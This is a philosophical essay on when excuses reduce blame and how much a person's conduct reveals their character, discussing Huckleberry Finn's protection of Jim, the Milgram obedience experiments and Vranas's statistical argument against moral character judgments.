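This is a good argument that moral ignorance *can* excuse, but it doesn't show how much it excuses Max. The journalist was unsure about a hard question and took trouble over it, so we have evidence that she cared about treating her family well. Sliwa makes a similar point in her earlier paper, using the examples of an overworked doctor who gives slightly too much weight to a patient's survival and too little to quality of life, and a Nazi who reports a Jewish family out of "duty". The doctor is trying to do what is best for the patient and goes wrong only at the last step, whereas the Nazi's plan could never be a way of treating people well. A moral mistake seems to excuse best when someone with the right concerns could easily have made it.

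Sliwa extends her view to mistakes of fact. In another of Rosen's examples, Goldberg investigates a fraud scrupulously and accuses Himmelfarb, whom a malicious colleague has framed. Himmelfarb goes to prison. Sliwa thinks Goldberg has an excuse but is still partly to blame, since he owes Himmelfarb an apology and whatever help he can give. Goldberg surely does owe these things, but nothing in the story makes him a worse man or investigator. So what someone owes after a wrong is a poor guide to their character.

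### Telling an excuse from an explanation

Gardner points out that after we understand someone's reasons, we still have to assess them. Knowing that a man stole out of greed explains the theft but does nothing to excuse him, even though a complete enough explanation can make any act seem forgivable.

A practical test of an excuse is whether someone who cared about the victim as much as they should might easily have done the same thing in the same situation. Such a person might well have put the poison in Smith's tea if it was in the sugar bowl. They might have shouted at a toddler after a night without sleep. They would not have told a friend's secret to get attention, because their concern for the friend would have stopped them. Wanting attention explains the betrayal only together with a lack of concern.

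It also helps to ask how the person got into that state. Sliwa asks why someone who knows that missing their morning coffee makes them snap at people doesn't keep an emergency jar of instant. It also matters whether the person behaves better without the supposed excuse. If Mike is just as mean without a deadline, the deadline probably isn't why he's mean.

People who excuse everything tend to count any cause as an excuse. We can test for this by applying the same reasoning to greed or spite. If "he was under pressure" excuses a boss's shouting simply because it explains the shouting, then "he enjoys humiliating people" should excuse it too. Another sign is that, by their reasoning, the victim never has grounds for complaint.

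People who excuse nothing would judge Jones equally harshly whether he thought the powder was sugar or knew it was poison. Few people hold this view consistently. Even the blogger who wanted to judge people by the harm they do made an exception for accidents.

### "This is not like me"

The test applies to a single occasion, and a good record is not enough to pass it. Sliwa thinks that when we call a wrong "out of character", we are expressing confidence that there is some excuse. If a considerate friend says something cruel, we suppose that she didn't realise how it would sound, or had lost control of herself. This is a sensible guess, but if she then tells us that she knew exactly what she was saying and had been looking forward to it, her record no longer gives us reason to excuse her.

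Excuses usually reduce blame for a single act because of what the agent knew, wanted or could control at the time. This mostly favours the reasons account of such blame. Gardner's account is a partial exception because it uses standards of character, but he applies them to the agent's behaviour on that occasion rather than their usual behaviour.

A good record matters more when a person has no excuse. Gardner accepts that acting out of character, together with remorse, can be a reason to forgive someone or for a court to show mercy, but he adds that people with an excuse need neither forgiveness nor mercy. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, also separates excusing from forgiving. Sliwa agrees that they differ but thinks they often go together, since there is nothing strange about saying "I've been really anxious, and I'm sorry I snapped at you". If excuses only reduce blame, there is usually still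 something to forgive.

A good record also helps us predict what someone will do. The friend whose secret got out may have every right to be angry, but if this was one lapse in twenty years, it may still be sensible for her to confide in the same person again. The excuse also helps her see what to watch for. If the secret slipped out after three nights awake with a teething baby, she can keep the next one to herself until the teething is over.

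## Judging conduct the agent did not reflect on

The friend who let the secret slip knew that she was talking, but people also do many things without deciding to, and often without noticing. They pass the salt when asked, set off towards the office on a Saturday, flinch, and forget appointments. It is hard to say what such conduct shows about them, especially when it conflicts with what they believe.

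Some conduct that an agent did not reflect on shows nothing about their character. Arpaly borrows an example from Donald Davidson, of a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement of what is best *akrasia*, and Arpaly calls it *inverse akrasia* when the act is nevertheless right. If people ought to brush their teeth every night, the man's act is inverse akrasia, but he deserves no credit for it if he acted only from habit.

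Being unaware of what we are doing doesn't make it an accident. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, gives the example of riding a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first steers briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they have learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to. Holton suggests the small slights people call microaggressions may be similar.

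### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known case of inverse akrasia comes from Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of thirteen or fourteen, is running away from a violent father in Missouri, a slave state. Jim, an adult slave, is running away from his owner, Miss Watson, because he has overheard that she plans to sell him to a trader who will take him to New Orleans. They travel down the Mississippi on a raft.

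Huck begins to feel guilty as he and Jim approach Cairo, Illinois, where Jim expects to be free. Miss Watson has never harmed Huck, and he is helping her property escape. Then Jim says he will save up to buy his wife and two children, and will get an abolitionist to steal the children if their owner won't sell. This horrifies Huck, because the children's owner has never harmed him either. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather".

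As Huck sets off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Two armed men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, but "the words wouldn't come", and he says the man is white. He then keeps them away from the raft by leading them to believe the man is his father and has smallpox.

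Huck goes back to the raft believing that he has done wrong, and blames his upbringing. Then he thinks that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. He decides to stop bothering about right and wrong, and to do "whichever come handiest at the time".

### What moved Huck

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, read Huck's failure to turn Jim in as a case of sympathy overcoming bad morality. He noticed that Huck gives reasons for turning Jim in but none against it, reporting only that Jim's words took the "tuck" out of him and made him feel sick. Bennett didn't think people should always act on sympathy. For example, a mother who gives in to her sick child's screams may keep the child from seeing a doctor it needs.

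Arpaly thinks Bennett's reading makes Huck merely squeamish, a racist boy who happens to do something good. On her own reading, Huck has spent so long talking to Jim that he has come to see him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. He has already surprised himself by apologising to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he saw Jim as less than human. He finds he can't hand Jim over largely because Jim is a person. He is therefore responding to what makes handing Jim over wrong, and deserves praise even though he doesn't believe he is doing right.

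These readings are closer than they look. Bennett describes sympathy as a feeling for someone in his plight, and Jim's plight is a good reason not to hand him over. Huck mentions no such reason, but that is weak evidence that none moved him, since people are often wrong about why they act. His smallpox story is also evidence that he was not merely squeamish, because squeamishness could have left him tongue-tied but would not have helped him come up with such a good lie.

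James Montmarquet argues that Huck is blameless but not praiseworthy. Huck lacks the belief that he ought to help Jim, and we can't blame a boy with his upbringing for lacking it. But Montmarquet thinks that blamelessly lacking a praiseworthy belief doesn't earn someone praise. He is right that Huck doesn't deserve credit just because his mistake was understandable. This doesn't show, however, that Huck needed the belief to deserve praise, since the woman who helped with the groceries didn't need such a belief either.

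An agent may deserve less credit for a good act if they believe it is wrong than if they have no belief about it. In a recent paper, Arpaly argues that we can't credit both people who act from a desire to do right and people like Huck. She thinks that if the desire to do right earns credit, then someone who does wrong from that desire, through an honest moral mistake, must be blameless. But if moral mistakes excuse people as factual mistakes do, they should also cancel credit. If Eve gives Sasha vitamins that she believes are poison, she deserves no credit for helping him. By the same reasoning, Huck would deserve none for helping Jim, because he believes that helping him is wrong.

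This challenges Isserow's view that either motive can earn credit, but there are two possible replies. First, if moral mistakes only reduce blame, as Sliwa argues, then Huck's mistake may only reduce his credit. Second, Eve's mistake keeps her from knowing the fact that makes the pill good for Sasha, whereas Huck knows that Jim wants to be free and that Jim trusts him.

Holton doubts that Huck is acting against his judgement. He calls the condition that Arpaly describes *moral blindsight*, after patients who can respond to objects they seem unaware of seeing. Someone with moral blindsight acts for a moral reason without being aware of it. Holton's evidence against Arpaly's reading comes from a tour that Twain made about ten years after writing the novel. Twain introduced the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience", and added a line in which Huck can't tell whether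 he is doing right or wrong. On Holton's reading, Huck has no settled judgement to act against, and his conscience would have troubled him whatever he did.

The added line is good evidence of how Twain later understood Huck. But in the published chapter, Huck is unsure only whether he is *glad* he set out, and afterwards he says he "knowed very well" that he had done wrong.

Holton also expects moral blindsight to be rare in real life, because people like to think well of themselves and so have every incentive to notice their good motives. He adds that sympathy tends to produce moral beliefs, much as seeing a thing tends to make us believe it is there. But people can know what moves them without recognising it as moral. Arpaly's example is Ted, who thinks that morality is mostly about avoiding drink, gambling and sex, and says he isn't very moral. He buys a drink for a friend in crisis to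 help her relax and talk. Ted knows he is doing it because he wants her to feel better, but his poor theory of morality keeps him from seeing that as a moral reason.

### What the rest of the novel shows

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that philosophers have ignored the end of Twain's novel. The Phelps family locks Jim in a cabin, and Huck enlists his friend Tom Sawyer to help free him. They could free him easily, but Tom wants an escape like those in adventure novels, so they drag it out for three weeks. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck objects to some of Tom's plans as impractical but never as cruel, and he says that nothing could have worked better than the candlestick.

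When Tom is wounded, Jim gives up his chance of escape to stay with him, and Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside". Clarke takes this to mean that Huck has made an exception for one man and still thinks other black people are inferior. He suggests that when Huck met the slave hunters, he may have felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves got. That feeling would explain the lie as well as Arpaly's reading does, but Clarke thinks that, on her account, Huck would deserve no praise for acting on it.

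Clarke is right that the lie alone can't settle the matter, but his conclusion about praise is too strict. If Huck couldn't bear to see Jim sold down the river and parted from his family, he was responding to part of what made it wrong to hand Jim over, even if he didn't see that Jim was his equal.

It is also unclear how much we can infer about Huck from the final chapters. Many literary critics read them as an allegory of how the United States treated black people after the Civil War. Holton sets them aside because Twain seems to have stopped portraying Huck's psychology with any care. Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly, since it requires only that a boy with the motives she describes could exist. Holton answers that we admire Huck after reading many pages about him and Jim, and can't assume we would feel the same about a boy in an altered story.

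Other parts of the novel give better evidence of why Huck protected Jim. Huck later writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is, then tears up the letter and says he'll go to hell. This is strong evidence that he cared about Jim, because if he had merely lost his nerve with the slave hunters, we would expect him to give Jim up once he had time to think. If he had come to see slaves in general as people like himself, we would expect him to worry about the others he meets. He disapproves of sales that split up families, but Clarke finds that he shows no particular concern for any of the dozen or so other slaves he deals with after lying for Jim.

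Bennett's reading has some support in the scene where Huck feels sick and sorry when he sees a mob punishing the two conmen who had sold Jim. He seems to pity people quite readily, whatever he thinks of them. The book has no scene in which Huck could betray a runaway he had never met. Without one, the safest conclusion is that he cared deeply about Jim as a friend, which is to his credit, and had only begun to see what was wrong with slavery.

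### Whether the agent has to endorse the motive

Some philosophers think a motive belongs to an agent, in the sense that matters for judging them, only if the agent endorses it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's example is a drug addict who hates his craving and wishes it did not move him. When he takes the drug, he seems to be overcome by the craving rather than acting on a motive of his own.

This view works well for addictions and compulsions but badly for Huck, who disowns his kindness. Its defenders can praise him only indirectly, for having trained his feelings well, but Arpaly points out that he hasn't trained them at all. She thinks we judge many people by motives they don't endorse. One of her examples is a student who waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping other students.

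Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, repeats a more general argument against tying reasons to reflection. Deliberating is itself something we do, so if we could respond to reasons only by deliberating first, we would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. We must therefore be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating. This leaves room for a weaker view, on which we need only be willing to endorse the motive if asked, but Huck would fail that test too.

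### Forgetting and bias

If people can earn credit for unreflective kindness, unreflective failings can presumably count against them. The philosopher Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She had not chosen to forget it or meant to hurt anyone, but she was mortified when she realised and rang to apologise. Smith argues that what we notice and remember depends partly on what we think important, so forgetting something can reflect badly on us even when we didn't choose to forget it.

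This explains why the friend might feel hurt, but one forgotten birthday is weak evidence that Smith didn't care. People with poor memories forget things they care about. The evidence would be stronger if she remembered her boss's birthday every year and forgot only her friend's. Her mortification is evidence that she did care, and she didn't choose it any more than she chose to forget.

Implicit bias is a harder case. Arpaly mentions people with liberal views who cross the road when a person of a different race appears. Unlike Huck, they have good opinions and bad reactions. Anyone who says the reaction isn't really theirs because they don't endorse it must say the same of Huck's loyalty. Someone who judges people by what they respond to can praise Huck and criticise the liberals, which seems fairer.

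The two reactions may still differ in what they show. Huck's came from knowing Jim for a long time, and it was strong enough to make him defy what he had been taught. The liberal may have picked up a fearful association from the news without ever coming to value anyone less. That depends on what else the association affects. If he also interrupts his black colleagues more than his white ones, and trusts their work less, he is failing to respect people he knows, and fear of strangers can't explain it. We can criticise him for this even if he would be horrified to find out.

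Feelings that don't affect what a person does are weaker evidence of character. Bennett thought that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, kept his human sympathies but overrode them, and took his stomach convulsions as a sign of the strain. Holton replies that Himmler, in the speech Bennett quotes, restricted decency to people "of our own blood". Himmler had also discussed his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, long before the killings. Any sympathy he did feel saved nobody. Driver (2003), reviewing Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue*, makes a similar point about monsters who do terrible things while tormented by their own behaviour. They respond emotionally to the right reasons, but their actions don't change.

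### Quick and slow decisions

Many people assume that a quick response shows what someone is really like. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) tested how observers use the speed of a decision to judge character. In the study, 119 students and local residents in Berkeley read about two men who each find a wallet full of cash in a supermarket car park. Justin decides quickly, while Nate decides after long and careful thought. Some participants read that both men handed in the wallet, and the rest read that both kept the money.

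Participants rated Justin's character higher than Nate's when both men returned the wallet, and lower when both kept it. Both differences were far larger than chance would explain (t = 7.71 and t = 8.28). Participants also thought Justin was much more certain of his decision (6.17 versus 2.33 on a seven-point scale). When the researchers controlled for perceived certainty, the difference in character ratings disappeared.

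In a second experiment, 553 students each read one version of a story about Pamela, who struggles to support her two children. Her wealthy employer takes a suspicious interest in her son and offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She decides in either three seconds or three days. Students who read that she accepted thought worse of her if she had decided quickly. When she refused, a quick decision made her look only slightly better, and this difference could have been due to chance (p = .09). Students also thought her motives were less mixed when she decided quickly.

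An earlier study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that people condemned a hospital director more the longer he thought about whether to pay for a sick child's transplant, whichever way he decided. But when Critcher and colleagues gave 181 students the version in which he lets the child die, the students were more inclined to punish him if he had decided quickly (4.15 on a nine-point scale) than if he had decided slowly (3.39).

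These experiments are good evidence that observers treat speed as a sign of unmixed motives, at least when the act is bad. They can't show that observers are right to do so, because the characters were invented and had no real motives. Critcher and colleagues mention other reasons why a decision might be quick or slow. Justin might return the wallet at once because he is rich and the money doesn't tempt him. Someone else might decide quickly because they haven't understood what is at stake, or slowly because the question is new to them. In a later article, *When Does a Defendant’s Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?* (2013), Critcher and Inbar distinguish people who act fast because they are upset from people who are merely rash, and expect only rashness to make observers harsher.

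The experiments also don't cover people who have to answer immediately, as Huck did. Psychologists once hoped that reaction-time tests would show people's prejudices undistorted, because nobody would have time to disguise them. But people under time pressure may just as easily fall back on whatever they have heard most often. Huck's case also doesn't fit the theory that the quick response is the real one, because he protected Jim both when he had a second to answer and when he had time to write a letter.

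### Whether it is better not to think

Arridge makes the stronger claim that spontaneity adds to the moral worth of an act. His main example is Margot, who sheltered people fleeing from the Nazis and worked with the Dutch resistance. The Gestapo arrested her at least six times. The political scientist Kristen Monroe later interviewed her and asked repeatedly how she had decided to help. Margot answered that she "never even thought about it".

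Arridge compares good people to expert drivers. A learner has to think about every manoeuvre, while an expert responds to the road correctly without thinking. We deliberate only when we are unsure what to do, and he argues that a fully good person would not be unsure. So he thinks an act has the fullest moral worth when it is both spontaneous and a response to the reasons that make it right. Someone who has to work out the right answer can still deserve a great deal of credit, but less than Margot does.

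He supports this with two examples. Aled and Bryony each see their partner and a stranger drowning, and can save only one. Aled weighs the pros and cons, concludes that he ought to save his partner, and does so. Bryony jumps straight in to save hers, and most of us would prefer to be married to Bryony.

Charlie Kurth objects that anxious uncertainty can be the right response to a hard choice, such as whether to put refugees before one's own family, because it shows that we appreciate what is at stake. Arridge replies that Margot faced this kind of choice and did not feel uncertain. He adds that people can feel torn between two options while knowing which one they must take.

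Margot's testimony deserves respect, but she is remembering her own thinking, and sincere people can be wrong about that. Monroe also pointed out to her that the rescues must have taken a lot of planning. Arridge says that an expert can plan spontaneously too, as a parent does when a child comes home upset. That may be true, but "spontaneous" then covers much of what we would ordinarily call thinking.

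Speed is more plausibly evidence of how much someone cares than something that matters in itself, and the pair of rescues doesn't show otherwise. Aled's hesitation is disturbing because it suggests that he doesn't love his partner very much. If he had paused only to see which swimmer was about to go under, we would not hold it against him. This fits the wallet experiment, in which speed made no further difference once the researchers had allowed for how certain each man seemed. Speed is sometimes poor evidence, since a woman who stops to think about her children before hiding a stranger may care about the stranger as much as Margot did.

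### A working rule

An unreflective act is evidence of a value if it depends on facts that someone with that value would care about, and if habit, fright or tiredness would not have produced it just as easily. Otherwise we should not count it as evidence. The man who brushed his teeth would have done so whatever he thought of dental health, but Huck's lie depended on who was on the raft. We can be more confident in the inference when a response recurs in different conditions, as Huck's did, or when the person's first reaction on noticing a lapse is to correct it.

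The rule works less well for habits that have outlived their reasons. Suppose a father began checking the stove every night when his children were small, and still checks it when they are away. On those nights he isn't responding to any danger to them, so the rule treats the check as noise. But he wouldn't have formed the habit if he hadn't cared about them, and it would be odd to ignore that.

Phobias are easier to set aside, because a fear of heights persists even on a balcony that the person knows is safe. The liberal who crosses the road is the hardest case, because his reaction depends on race and he sincerely rejects that reaction. If we tell him about it and he stops, we learn that he cares about treating people equally, at least when he is paying attention. But he is now watching himself, so we can no longer learn much from his conduct about how he reacts when he isn't.

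## How much a person's record shows

We usually decide what sort of person someone is from a few acts, or only one, and rarely get to tell them about a lapse and watch what they do next. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, think this habit of inferring character from acts explains a good deal about moral judgement. They describe people as "intuitive virtue theorists", who often ask whether a person is good or bad when psychologists expect them to ask whether an act was right or wrong.

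In one study, participants read about a man who beat his girlfriend or a man who beat his girlfriend's cat. They judged beating the girlfriend more immoral, but they thought the man who beat the cat was more cold-hearted and sadistic. People can also judge an act and a person's character differently when the act seems right. Participants thought a hospital administrator made a praiseworthy decision when he bought equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for one boy's operation. They still thought less of his character, because letting the boy die seemed to show a lack of empathy.

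On this account, people learn more from an act if it is rare or extreme, if it requires a sacrifice, or if few motives could explain it. Stealing seems more informative than giving to charity, since a donor may only want to look good. In a hiring exercise, participants preferred paying one candidate an extra $1 million in salary to hiring another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table.

In *Deconstructing moral character judgments* (2021), Hartman, Blakey and Gray explain the cat result differently. Beating a cat is stranger than beating a girlfriend, and people expect someone who does strange and nasty things to do more harm in future. Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been right about the man, because other research links cruelty to animals with antisocial behaviour. That would be a good reason to avoid him, but it doesn't show that he is worse than a man who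 already attacks people.

In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues tested whether people blame someone more for an act that seems to express who he really is. In their first study, 151 people read that Jim had taken his roommate's ice cream or spoiled a TV show for him, either by accident or on purpose. They said how much blame Jim deserved, then learned that he had a relevant vice, such as dishonesty, or a relevant virtue, and could revise their answer on a scale from −3 to 3. Learning of a vice raised blame by 1.76 points on average, and learning of a virtue lowered it by 0.52. In a second study, irrelevant information, such as that the wrongdoer was unhygienic, made no clear difference. In a third, people blamed Jim more when he was dishonest, partly because they thought the theft reflected the kind of person he was "deep down inside".

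This is closer to Hume's account of blame than to Hurka's claim that we ignore a person's other conduct when we judge an act. But people aren't always right to blame in this way. In the first study, learning about Jim's character changed how much people blamed him by about the same amount whether he had taken the ice cream by accident or on purpose. If it really was an accident, his dishonesty didn't cause it, and the extra blame looks like dislike of Jim.

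The participants also had an advantage over us, because the researchers told them what Jim was like. When we meet a new colleague, we have to work out their character from what we happen to see.

### Vranas's argument

In *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, Vranas (2009) argues that we are almost never justified in believing that someone is a good person, a bad person or something in between. Such beliefs are common. When he asked 189 psychology students how often they silently judged someone to be a good or bad person, most answered "somewhat frequently" or more often.

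He calls a person *fragmented* if they would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others. He argues that most people are fragmented, and that we hardly ever know enough about a particular person to tell whether they are an exception. He also argues that a fragmented person is neither good, bad nor intermediate. On his view, your belief that your neighbour is a good man may be true, but you are not justified in being confident about it, just as you would not be justified in being confident that your lottery ticket will win.

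An extreme case makes it less odd to claim that fragmented people are neither good, bad nor intermediate. In *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, Vranas (2004) imagines a man who rescues people from burning buildings and spends his summers volunteering at a camp for blind children, but also swindles elderly people out of their savings and lies in court for money. It would be strange to average these acts and call him intermediate.

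But the swindler actually does these things, whereas most people, if they are fragmented, are fragmented because of what they *would* do in situations they may never meet. Vranas counts hypothetical conduct too, and the case of Chester, whom only fear of the police keeps from molesting children, suggests that Vranas is right to. However, Chester already wants to molest children, while someone who would hurt a stranger under pressure from an experimenter may have no wish to hurt anyone. On the reasons account, this is a large difference, and counting the situations in which a person would behave well or badly leaves it out.

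### Dimes, screams and shocks

Vranas's evidence that most people are fragmented comes from social psychology. Most participants behaved badly in some experiments, and most behaved very well in others, for instance by risking an electric shock to help a man who seemed to be getting one.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris had already used such experiments to argue against Aristotle's account of character. Their view, *situationism*, is that behaviour depends more on the situation, and less on the person, than we usually think. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with a study by Isen and Levin in which a woman dropped a folder of papers as people left a phone booth. Of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

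Doris accepts that people are consistent in some ways. He thinks they have *local* traits, such as being helpful at the mall when in a good mood, which do not add up to compassion. He also warns that we see even our friends on few occasions and in much the same settings, so the regularity we notice in their behaviour may come from the settings.

The most famous of the experiments is Stanley Milgram's, from the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a memory study. Each volunteer had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. He complained about his heart, demanded to be let out and screamed, and after 330 volts he fell silent. If the volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue. In the basic version, 65 per cent of the 40 volunteers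 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Some defenders of Aristotle answer that he thought virtue was rare, so we should expect most people to fail such tests. This protects his theory but doesn't help anyone judge other people, because if few people are virtuous, most people with a good record are not. Others say that virtue means seeing what is morally important, which people may do even when they fail to act on it. Doris replies with an epitaph for such a person: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely".

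### How the experiments have held up

Some of the experiments are in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that researchers had trouble replicating the dime study, although other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. It also reports calls for psychology textbooks to drop Philip Zimbardo's prison experiment, in which volunteers playing guards mistreated volunteers playing prisoners.

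In a laboratory study of bystanders, 70 per cent of people who were alone tried to help a woman who seemed to have been hurt in the next room, but only 7 per cent did when they were sitting with a stranger who ignored her. Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security-camera recordings of real public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of cases. This is good news for victims, but most bystanders did not intervene. About 16 people were present at a typical incident, and fewer than four stepped in.

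The main doubt about Milgram's volunteers is whether they thought the shocks were real. Vranas estimates that 80 per cent of them went at least halfway up the scale and that 80 per cent were confident the shocks were painful. He multiplies the two figures and concludes that about 64 per cent knowingly did something deplorable. This assumes that belief and obedience were unrelated. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks stopped at lower levels on average than people who did not. So 64 per cent is probably too high. But even if every doubter went at least halfway, Vranas's figures would still leave 60 per cent who did so while confident the shocks were painful.

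A larger share may have had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions, in which most of the obedient subjects said they had continued because they believed the man was not being harmed. If they did believe this, they deserve much less blame. But they had just finished giving the shocks and needed an excuse, and the card-trick experiments show how easily people produce a reason after the fact. Vranas adds that someone who doubts he is torturing a man, but isn't certain, should still stop.

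The recordings also cast some doubt on the suggestion that the volunteers had a competing virtue, such as obedience or loyalty to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's study of 136 sessions. For each shock, the volunteer was supposed to read out a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct answer, in that order. None of the fully obedient volunteers followed this sequence every time. They broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, often by reading the next question over the man's screams, compared with 30.6 per cent for people who eventually refused.

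Someone devoted to the science of memory would have waited until the learner could hear the question. But the difference between the groups may be partly due to timing, because everyone broke the rules more as the screams increased, and the people who refused missed the later stages. The tapes also can't show whether the volunteers were callous or too upset to think. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver suggest fear of embarrassment as a motive, which people tend to overlook. Many people would find it excruciating to tell a confident professional that he is doing something monstrous.

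The obedience Milgram found seems fairly robust. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, describes a partial replication with modern ethical safeguards that found obedience at about Milgram's level, even among participants who had just watched someone else refuse. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people were as likely to follow harmful orders from a woman as from a man.

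So we have good reason to believe that many ordinary people would do something terrible under pressure from an authority, and weaker reason to believe that something as small as a dime determines whether people are kind or indifferent. Sreenivasan argues in *Errors about errors* (2002) that the experimental situations are poor tests of a character trait in any case. That is a fair objection to the claim that nobody has traits, but it is less useful against Vranas, whose argument requires only that most people would behave badly in many situations.

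### One bad act in 101 situations

Vranas uses a theorem to argue that we usually can't pick out the people who aren't fragmented. This wouldn't follow merely from most people being fragmented, since we can pick out people with green eyes although most people's are another colour.

In a simple version, there are 101 situations in which a man might behave badly. He has an even chance of doing so in each, independently of what he does in the others. Before we see him do anything, the probability that he would behave badly in most of them is 50 per cent. We then see him behave badly in one of them.

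This act can tip the majority only if the other 100 situations split exactly 50–50, and the probability of that is .0796, or about 8 per cent. In that case, we had already given him an even chance of tipping it the bad way. Seeing the act therefore adds only half of 8 per cent, and the probability of a bad majority rises from 50 to about 54 per cent. In general, if there are *S* situations and the chance of bad conduct in each is *p*, one bad act raises the probability that he would behave badly in more than *n* of them by:

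(1 − *p*) × the probability of exactly *n* bad acts in the other *S* − 1 situations

Here that is .5 × .0796, or .0398.

Several bad acts would be stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, ten bad acts out of ten would raise the probability of a bad majority to about 85 per cent. But the figure is this high because ten situations are a tenth of the list, and Vranas thinks the real list is indefinitely long. With 10,001 situations, the same ten acts would raise the probability only to about 54 per cent. Vranas accepts that we have known some people for decades, but says we have mostly seen them in the same few situations.

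The argument depends mainly on the assumption that situations are independent. That is like assuming a coin is fair, in which case no run of heads changes the odds on the next toss. But a new acquaintance is more like a coin that may be bent. Suppose that people differ in how often they behave badly, and that every rate from never to always is equally common. One bad act would then raise the probability that this man behaves badly in most situations from 50 to about 75 per cent, however long the list of situations. So we need to know how strongly people's conduct in one situation correlates with their conduct in another.

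### What the correlations show

Psychologists use a correlation to measure how well a person's behaviour in one situation predicts their behaviour in another. A correlation of 1 between two honesty tests would let us calculate a child's score on one exactly from their score on the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that one score didn't help in a straight-line prediction of the other. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, steal and lie, and found an average correlation of about .26 between tests. A child who cheated much more than average on one test was usually not much more dishonest than average on another.

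Vranas cites similar results for other traits. Dudycha recorded whether 307 college students were on time for classes, meals, church and other occasions, and found an average correlation of .19. Newcomb found .14 for introversion in 51 "problem boys". Peake observed 63 students for ten weeks and found .08 for conscientiousness and .05 for friendliness.

People behave much more consistently when the *same* situation recurs, so these figures don't mean that people are unpredictable. This is why we can usually predict what our friends will do, and why our predictions often fail when something unusual happens.

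The correlations don't show that situations matter far more than persons. The psychologists Funder and Ozer calculated that the effect of the experimenter's closeness on obedience in Milgram's studies, expressed as a correlation, was .36, which is larger than .26 but not enormously. Vranas claims only that correlations of this size are low enough for us to treat a person's conduct in different situations as roughly independent, and he says that he isn't comparing persons with situations.

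This is the weakest step in his argument. In the example where every rate of bad conduct is equally common, the correlation between conduct in any two situations is about .33. If we narrow the spread of rates until the correlation is .26, one bad act still raises the probability that a person's conduct is mostly bad from 50 to about 72 per cent. A correlation of .26 is low for predicting the person's next act, but not for judging whether they tend to act well or badly.

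Vranas could reply that someone who behaves deplorably in only a tenth of an indefinitely long list of situations still does so in many, and may well behave admirably in many others. That seems right, but his argument then depends mainly on the claim that such a person is neither good nor bad. We might prefer to say that someone who would nearly always behave well is a good person with some failings.

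### Adding up many observations

Seymour Epstein, a personality psychologist, argued that the low correlations come from relying on single observations. Testing honesty with one temptation is like testing intelligence with one question. If we average a person's behaviour over many situations, the chance influences in each should mostly cancel out. William Fleeson has made a similar argument using people's reports of what they are doing at different times of day. These reports vary a great deal from hour to hour, but each person's average is fairly stable.

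The *Spearman–Brown formula* shows how much adding up helps. If any two situations correlate at *r*, then two totals, each covering *K* different situations, correlate at:

*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = .26 and ten situations in each total, this is 2.6 / 3.34, or about .78. With 20 situations it is about .88, and it approaches 1 as the number of situations grows. By this calculation, we can learn a lot from a modest record about how honest someone is compared with other people.

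Vranas accepts the formula but thinks it rarely applies, because it requires every pair of situations to be equally closely related. Suppose we have watched someone at school and want to know how honest they are at parties. Two school situations presumably have more in common than a school situation and a party. If behaviour correlates at .3 between situations of the same kind and at .1 between situations of different kinds, the correlation between the school total and the party total cannot exceed a third, however many situations we observe.

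A long record also predicts one new act less well than it predicts a new total. Even if every pair of situations is equally correlated, the correlation between a record and a single act can't exceed the square root of *r*, which is about .51 when *r* is .26. The table compares the three cases.

| Situations in each total or record | Total with another total, all pairs at .26 | Total with a total of another kind (.3 within kinds, .1 between) | Record with one new act, all pairs at .26 |
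|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .26 | .10 | .26 |
| 10 | .78 | .27 | .45 |
| 20 | .88 | .30 | .48 |
| No limit | 1 | .33 | .51 |

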